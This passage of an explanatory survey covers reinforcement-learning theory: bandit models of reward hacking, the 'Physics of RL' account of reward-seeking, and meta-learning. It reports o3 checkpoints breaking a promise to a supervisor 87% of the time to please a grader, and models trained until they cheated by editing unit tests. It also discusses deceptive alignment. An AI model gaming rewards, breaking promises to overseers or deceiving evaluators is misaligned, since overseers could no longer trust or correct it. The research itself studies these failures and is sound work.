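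| A mediocre output that starts out likelier than the best one earns a low reward | Beneficial, because the policy no longer stalls on it |

The same mechanism causes slow escape under exact gradients. If the mediocre output's reward drops below the average, its logit falls from the start and the policy never gets stuck on it. In the three-armed bandit above, lowering the reward for honest work from 0.8 to 0 cuts the time the top arm takes to reach 50% from about 1,800 to about 62.

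Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let π(a\*) be the initial probability of the best output. With the true reward, under conditions on the starting policy, the time training takes to get close to the optimum is at least on the order of π(a\*)^(−14/13). If the mediocre output's reward is lowered, the time is at most on the order of π(a\*)^(−1). The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only tenfold each time π(a\*) falls by thirteen orders of magnitude, so the theorem proves that the effect exists but is a poor guide to its usual size.

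An exploit is often a rare output at first, so a reward error labeled "benign" because the output is rare may stop being harmless later in training. To cover a longer training time, the guarantee requires an exponentially smaller initial probability. For an exploit that starts at 1%, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, it ensures that the policy stays within 10 percentage points of the one trained on the true reward for only about 0.3 units of time. This is very pessimistic, since the exploit in the table above stayed near or below 1% for about 1,500 units before it took over.

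Whether partial credit helps or hinders learning also depends on how similar the features of a half-right answer are to those of a right one. Shang and colleagues proved that if the linear features of the mediocre and best outputs point in opposing directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If the features are very similar, progress on the mediocre output helps, and lowering its reward can even prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

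### Tests on reward models and partial credit

Shang and colleagues first applied this to reward models, the networks that score responses in training on human preferences. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response highest. Shang and colleagues' alternative does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected responses score below the language model's current average, because policy gradient would not reinforce those responses.

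They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models and three runs for each pairing. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. The new measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to good results. But its rank correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the language model was unlikely to produce, which the bandit analysis also suggests, did not consistently help. The theory therefore identifies a real flaw in the usual measure but explains rather little of what makes a reward model work.

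The second test is closer to the bandit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all had the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

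The bandit analysis of slow escape predicted this trap for partial credit, but MNIST could not be used to test it. Suppose the model meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. 3% of responses meet both and 57% meet only the easy one. With partial credit, the mean reward is 0.325, so the logit for "both" rises at 0.03 × 0.675 = 0.020 and the logit for "easy only" rises at 0.57 × 0.175 = 0.100. With the all-or-nothing reward, the mean is 0.03, so "both" rises at 0.029 and "easy only" falls at 0.017.

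That calculation treats each combination of constraints as a separate arm. If the model instead had one independent parameter per constraint, partial credit would always raise the probability of satisfying the hard constraint, though only half as fast as the all-or-nothing reward would once the model had mastered the easy one. That slowdown is too small to look like a trap, so the stall in Qwen3-1.7B suggests that learning one constraint interfered with learning the other.

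The result does not always hold. In further experiments, Shang and colleagues found pairs of unequal constraints that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn without it. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal until the model produces a fully correct response, so partial credit may be the only way for the model to start learning.

### When thinking about the reward pays

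So far the arms have been kinds of behaviour, but a model can also come to cheat, or to do good work, because it reasons about what the grader wants. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a way to predict which motives training will produce, by finding the patterns of thought that do most to cause their own survival through the actions they lead to in training. Candidates include a drive for reward, a long-term plan that requires getting through training unchanged, and a patchwork of habits that happen to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases. At their best, these all produce the same behaviour in training, so they are equally rewarded motives of the kind discussed in the previous section.

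*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns part of this into equations. It asks when training should favour "reward-seeking", meaning that a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on it. In one environment (a type of training task), the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Here p is the probability that an attempt includes reasoning about the reward, s is the average reward of attempts with such reasoning, and l is the average reward without it. The post calls l the local skill, because it consists of habits that fit this environment. This is a two-armed bandit whose arms improve with practice. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of its own parameter, and following the gradient moves those parameters at the speeds

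$$\alpha_p\,p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \alpha_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants α, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each skill responds to training. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local habits.

Suppose the model reasons about the reward with probability p = 1%, earning an average reward of s = 0.6 when it does and l = 0.2 when it uses the local skill instead. All learnabilities equal 1. Reasoning about the reward earns three times as much, but because the model rarely does it, the parameter for it moves at only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.004. The parameter for the local skill moves at 0.158, forty times as fast. By the time the local skill also earns 0.6, p has risen only to 1.02%. After that, the local skill earns more and p falls.

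In a single environment, then, reward-seeking needs either a large lead in skill combined with slow local learning, or a skill that improves fast enough to overtake. Many environments can change the outcome through transfer. Suppose there are N similar environments, and a fraction c of each update to p carries over to every other environment. The effective learnability of reasoning about reward becomes

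$$\alpha_p\,\big(1+(N-1)\,c\big)$$

If local habits do not transfer between environments, adding environments does not change how fast each habit is learned. It only speeds up learning of the general skill that competes with them.

The critical number of environments follows from how far p can rise before the local skill catches up. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate equal to the effective learnability times the skill gap, s − l. Adding up the gap over time until it closes gives a total G, which is about 1.86 in the example. Reward-seeking takes over if 1/p gets close to zero before then, which requires

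$$\alpha_p\,\big(1+(N-1)\,c\big) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{p_0\,G}$$

where p₀ is the starting probability. With full transfer (c = 1), that takes about 54 environments when p₀ is 1%, and about 540 when it is 0.1%. If only a tenth of each update carries over, 1% already requires about 530. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the critical number against p₀ is close to a straight line, which is the "scaling law" of the post's title. A model that almost never thinks about its grader could therefore still become a reward-seeker if its training is varied enough.

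The direction of this result depends on reasoning about reward transferring between environments better than local habits do. If both transferred equally well, both would speed up equally and N would make no difference. Working out what the grader checks plausibly applies more widely than a trick for one kind of puzzle, but the model assumes this, so its simulations cannot be evidence for it.

The post also tried environments that differed from one another. It placed them as points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, let transfer weaken with distance, and drew starting values and learnabilities at random. The relation kept its shape for up to 10,000 environments, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. (The simulations rescaled the distances to match at one point, so only the slopes of the lines have meaning.)

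### Assumptions, objections and proposed experiments

*Physics of RL* lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either reasons about the reward or does not, that a single number describes the tendency to do so in each environment, and that transfers between environments are additive. It also assumes that getting better at a task without reasoning about the reward does not improve attempts that do reason about it. This is probably wrong, since both kinds of attempt need the same arithmetic or programming, and the post notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Finally, it assumes that training runs on all environments at once and continues until nothing changes.

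One commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that it lacks a cost term. If a single general habit can replace hundreds of local ones, a network with limited capacity should drift towards the general habit, whatever its starting probability. But if reasoning about reward only works when the model also has the local skills, the extra effort is wasted and the model should stop reasoning about reward. The post sets aside one such term, a penalty on long reasoning, which would directly lower s relative to l.

 

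Other comments concerned deception. The post calls reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect its own goals. A commenter imagined an AI meant to promote dumbbells that learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached, and hides this because hiding it leads to more of them. A reply said that protecting a goal from training does require reasoning about reward, but that a model might only try to avoid being rated unsafe and withheld from deployment, and could deceive its evaluators without reasoning about reward. If so, a low rate of reasoning about reward would not rule out deception.

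According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an AI's motives may also change through reflection and deliberation, or through exchanges between many copies of it after deployment. Selection by reward doesn't account for either process, and the post raises the possibility that reflection matters most.

*Physics of RL* proposes to test its equations on small model organisms, because too much happens at once in a full-scale training run. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a language model to reason this way at a known rate. Training on one environment at a time would show whether this reasoning takes over faster when the skill gap is larger, and how far the reasoning and the local habits each transfer to the other environments. Training on progressively larger sets of environments would then show whether a lower starting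 rate is enough.

### Reward-seeking in o3

The closest test since then, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tracks reward-seeking over one large training run. It uses four checkpoints of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that trained capabilities without safety training. To distinguish seeking reward from trying to help users, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other the preferences are swapped. A model counts as more reward-seeking the more its code follows the grader's supposed preference.

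Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoints favored the grader more than the early ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When those other authorities conflicted with one another, the checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

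The result was starker in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions.

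Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit unit tests. Training on coding tasks alone can therefore raise reward-seeking, without the variety that *Physics of RL* emphasises.

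These findings fit the prediction that reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking, but they do not test the critical number of environments. The o3 result comes from a single run and compares different amounts of training, not different numbers of environments. The measure is also broader than the post's definition, since it counts any behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, even without explicit reasoning. A direct test could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments for the same number of updates, then apply the same pair of invented document sets to each.

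## Memory and generalisation, which a fixed table leaves out

In the bandit models of reward hacking, as in the earlier ones, a policy changes only when training updates its parameters. Once training stops, a softmax table keeps picking each arm with the same probability, whatever rewards follow. Its logits for any input that never came up in training still have their starting values. A neural network can respond to new rewards after training stops, and can apply what it learned in training to new inputs. This matters for safety because developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour in training and then use it on other inputs.

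### Learning a new bandit with frozen weights

Suppose a learner faces a new two-armed bandit every 100 trials. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives 0. The better arm's average reward is then 2/3 and an arbitrary arm's is 1/2, so a policy that chooses arms with fixed probabilities collects about 16.7 fewer rewards per bandit than always choosing the better arm. A learner that remembers only the last trial can cut this shortfall to about 7.7 by repeating its choice after a reward and switching after a failure.

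Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a recurrent network on such bandits. A recurrent network's internal activity carries over from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. Theirs had 48 memory units and took as input its last action, the reward for that action and the trial number. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over 20,000 bandits. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits.

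With its weights frozen, the network still tried both arms and settled on the better one. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than Gittins indices, the strongest benchmark. Wang and colleagues picked the best five of 100 settings on one half of the test bandits and averaged their scores on the other half. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance level, as a fixed table would.

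The strategy also depends on the bandits used in training. If one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, a success on one arm is as informative as a failure on the other. The best strategy is then to keep a single running count and play whichever arm it favours, with no separate exploration. In a neuroscience follow-up, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a network on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1. It found the better arm faster than a network trained on independent arms.

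They also tested a network with frozen weights on a bandit that alternated between stable and rapidly changing payoffs. New rewards influenced the network more in the changing periods, as they do people, and 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. The learning rates that describe its behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one applies to estimates of reward and the other to weights, but the network adapted within a few trials without any weight update.

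### An emergent learner or an ordinary policy?

These results started a long argument on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site. One side was alarmed that a second learning algorithm had appeared without anyone designing it. It seemed to need only a network with memory, training by reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks. Because these conditions are common, they worried that future networks might often contain optimisation processes of their own, which safety researchers call mesa-optimisation, perhaps with goals that differ from the training objective.

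Critics thought the result followed from elementary theory. When a network's input doesn't show which arm is good, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, and successful training finds a good policy. A network that plays Pong uses the ball's position for the same reason. They accepted calling the result a learning algorithm, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind about mesa-optimisation. Behaviour alone also can't show whether a network searches through options or follows a simpler rule.

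A third position was that the degree of learning matters. A network may only recognise which familiar task it faces, work out an unfamiliar one on the spot, or do something in between. The more it works out, the less its training data constrain what it does. The main critic found this position reasonable.

A larger table supports the critics on the main point. In the independent bandits, four counts hold all the useful information about the past: the successes and failures on each arm. A table with a row for every possible set of counts over 100 trials has about 4.4 million rows, and a softmax policy on that table can represent the best strategy, but few people would say that the table had acquired goals. The network stores a similar strategy in roughly 10,000 weights, so it has found a compact rule. This rule is also better than "repeat after a reward", which does much worse than Thompson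 sampling.

Neither experiment tests whether the network has a separate goal. A frozen network receives reward only as an input, and in every bandit this input matched the reward that training had maximised. A researcher would have to make the two differ to find out what goal the network has.

### A solvable model with inputs that are always new

A network that works from images rarely sees the same input twice. In *The RL Perceptron* (2023; journal version 2025), Patel, Lee and colleagues analysed an exactly solvable model of this situation.

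The learner, or "student", has D weights. Each input is a list of D random numbers. The student multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers + or − according to the sign of the sum. A hidden "teacher" of the same form defines the right answer. An episode has T inputs, and in the basic version the student earns a reward only if it gets all T right. Its answers don't affect the inputs that follow. The weight update is a simplified form of REINFORCE, and simulations with exact REINFORCE gave qualitatively similar results.

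When D is large, accuracy on new inputs depends on just one number, the overlap ρ. This is the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. The probability of a right answer is

$$P = 1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

An untrained student has an overlap of about 0 and is right half the time. A table would never improve on this, because each input would need a new row.

Let r be the reward for a successful episode and c the penalty for a failed one, both multiplied by the learning rate. If the overall size of the student's weights is fixed at 1, Patel and colleagues' equations combine into

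$$\frac{d\rho}{d\alpha}=\frac{(r+c)(1-\rho^2)\,P^{T-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}-\frac{\rho}{2T}\Big[r^2P^T+c^2\big(1-P^T\big)\Big]$$

where α is the number of episodes divided by D. The first term is the learning signal, and the second is the damage from noisy updates.

With no penalty and T = 12, the factor P^(T−1) starts at 1/2,048, so the reward barely changes for a long time. By the time the student gets 75% of its answers right, the first term is about 43 times as large, and the reward rises quickly. Each extra decision nearly doubles the length of the plateau. The result is almost the same for a two-armed bandit, where an extra decision halves the starting probability of the good arm and so doubles the escape time.

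A penalty for failure speeds up early learning, but it can also trap the student. With T = 13, r = 1 and c = 0.5, the equation has a stable point where the student is right about 90% of the time and another where it is right only 50.6% of the time. A student that starts at random ends up at the second. Nearly every early episode fails, so the penalty adds noise to almost every update. (In simulations, chance sometimes carried the student from the bad point to the good one.)

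A penalty acts as a baseline here because the learning signal depends only on the gap between success and failure. Chung and colleagues showed that baselines with equal noise can lead to different outcomes, whereas in this model the noise determines where learning ends.

### Lenient rewards and the last mistakes

Patel and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for getting at least n of the 13 answers right, instead of all 13. An untrained student gets all 13 right once in 8,192 episodes on average, but gets at least 10 right in 4.6% of episodes. The lenient reward therefore sped up learning at first, but it left the student less accurate in the end.

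A lenient reward barely distinguishes good students from perfect ones. A student that is right 95% of the time gets at least ten of thirteen answers right in 99.7% of episodes, but all thirteen in only 51%. If ten right answers are enough for the reward, the student has little to gain from correcting its remaining mistakes, and each rewarded episode also reinforces any wrong answers in it. A bandit whose arms are whole answer sheets predicts part of this, because ten right answers earn the same reward as thirteen, but it does not predict how accurate the student will be on new inputs.

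The theory was also tested outside the model, on two video games. In one, a modified version of Bossfight, the agent moved left or right to dodge projectiles and earned a reward if it survived 100 steps. On average over ten runs, agents trained with four lives learned faster than agents trained with one, but the one-life agents eventually did better when both were tested with one life. The policy was a single layer of weights on 6,720 pixel values, so the result extends the theory to realistic inputs and to actions with consequences, but not to deep networks.

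Patel and colleagues trained a deep network to play Pong and varied how long the agent had to survive to earn a reward. Stricter requirements slowed learning, as predicted. Agents that had to last 70 steps later began to improve faster than those that had to last 50 or 30, but agents that had to last 90 steps never caught up. Training ended before any group had levelled off, so the trade-off in final accuracy is still untested in a deep network.

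### From simple policies to complex ones

The overlap in the RL perceptron measures progress towards one correct rule. A deeper network can also learn a different rule that works in most training episodes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training moves through a series of such rules, from simple to complex.

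Their theory is about an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and shifts it as data arrive. After n episodes, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$n\,G+\lambda\log n$$

G is regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. When the amount of data, n, is small, a simple policy can beat a more complex one with lower regret. The order reverses when n/log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

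Elliott and colleagues tested this on a mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 room. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random place. They trained a deep convolutional network with REINFORCE and no baseline. Many runs passed through three stages:

| Policy | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
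| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The estimates are averages over 25 runs in which 60% of episodes had randomly placed cheese. Regret stayed almost flat within each stage and dropped sharply between stages, while λ jumped. The formula would put the switch at about 8,900 episodes if the first two policies differed in regret by 0.1, and at about 114,000 if they differed by 0.01.

Some runs skipped the middle stage, the corner policy. Unlike the first policy, the corner policy doesn't waste steps pushing against walls, and it reaches cheese up and to the left of the mouse, which the first policy often misses. When future rewards lost only 1% of their value per step, wasted steps reduced the value of later rewards only a little, so the mouse had less to gain from the corner policy. That may be why, in two such settings, every run went straight from the first policy to the last.

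A table would also learn the corner layouts first, because with 60% random placement the cheese is in the corner about 82 times as often as in any other given square. But in the other layouts the table would still move at random, whereas the network headed for the corner. If training stopped in the middle stage, the network would move competently towards the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

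In the two-context bandit of Schaul and colleagues, shared parameters produce plateaus, and the explanation does not involve complexity. In the gridworld, λ rises when regret falls, but this does not show that complexity causes the delay. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how their Bayesian learner relates to gradient training. They still warn that if a safe policy is optimal but complex, training may settle on a simpler policy that is neither safe nor optimal. In tabular theory, training can also stay at a bad policy for a long time, but this depends on starting probabilities and rewards, not on how many settings of the weights produce each policy.

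### Predicting preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young studied what agents pursue when two possible goals are present. They trained 108 agents to walk through mazes, shown as images, to an object such as a red cross. The agents had different training histories. Some had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway through training. Each agent then faced 276 new pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals, for 100 episodes per pair.

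The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although they had never been trained to choose between objects. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's preference in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal remained attractive after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became even more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less appeal.

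Brown and Young's model of these results is close to a bandit with linear features. An object's value v is a weighted sum of its features. When the agent chooses between going to the object and doing nothing, it goes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training follows the exact gradient of the probability of reaching the goal plus τ times an entropy bonus. At convergence, the goal's value is 1/τ. The best fit to the agents has τ = 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

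A simplified version shows how the order of training matters. Suppose all features start at 0 and learn equally fast.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.72 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 0.72 equally, so the cross shape gains half as much as it would have without the earlier training. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking". If the goals shared no features, the order of training would make no difference, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in that case.

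The full model also has a matrix that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one affects the others. With 57 numbers fitted to 298 agents, some of which were trained with a distracting object in the maze, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training stage got 77%. A version that left out the order of the stages got 87%, so order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation.

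Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two stages, with about half the error of random guessing. That is a strong result for such a small model of a network with 4.8 million weights, although each training history had only one run and all agents shared one architecture.

### Which of these a bandit could have predicted

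| Behaviour | Table with a row per input | What a bandit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a new bandit with frozen weights | No | A row for every relevant history |
| A long plateau when reward is rare | Yes | Nothing more |
| Right answers on new inputs | No | Features shared between inputs |
| Remaining mistakes under a lenient reward | Partly, as a tie between arms | Features and sampling noise |
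| Heading for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere | No | A parameter shared between layouts |
| Passing from simple policies to complex ones | No | A measure of the network's complexity |
| Old goals persisting and blocking new ones | No | Linear features |
| Preferring shape to colour | No | Measurements from trained networks |

Linear features are very useful, but someone has to know what the features are and how the network relates them. Brown and Young chose the colours and shapes themselves and could estimate the similarities from hundreds of trained agents. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, where behaviour can also carry over between prompts, as it did with Alice and Bob.
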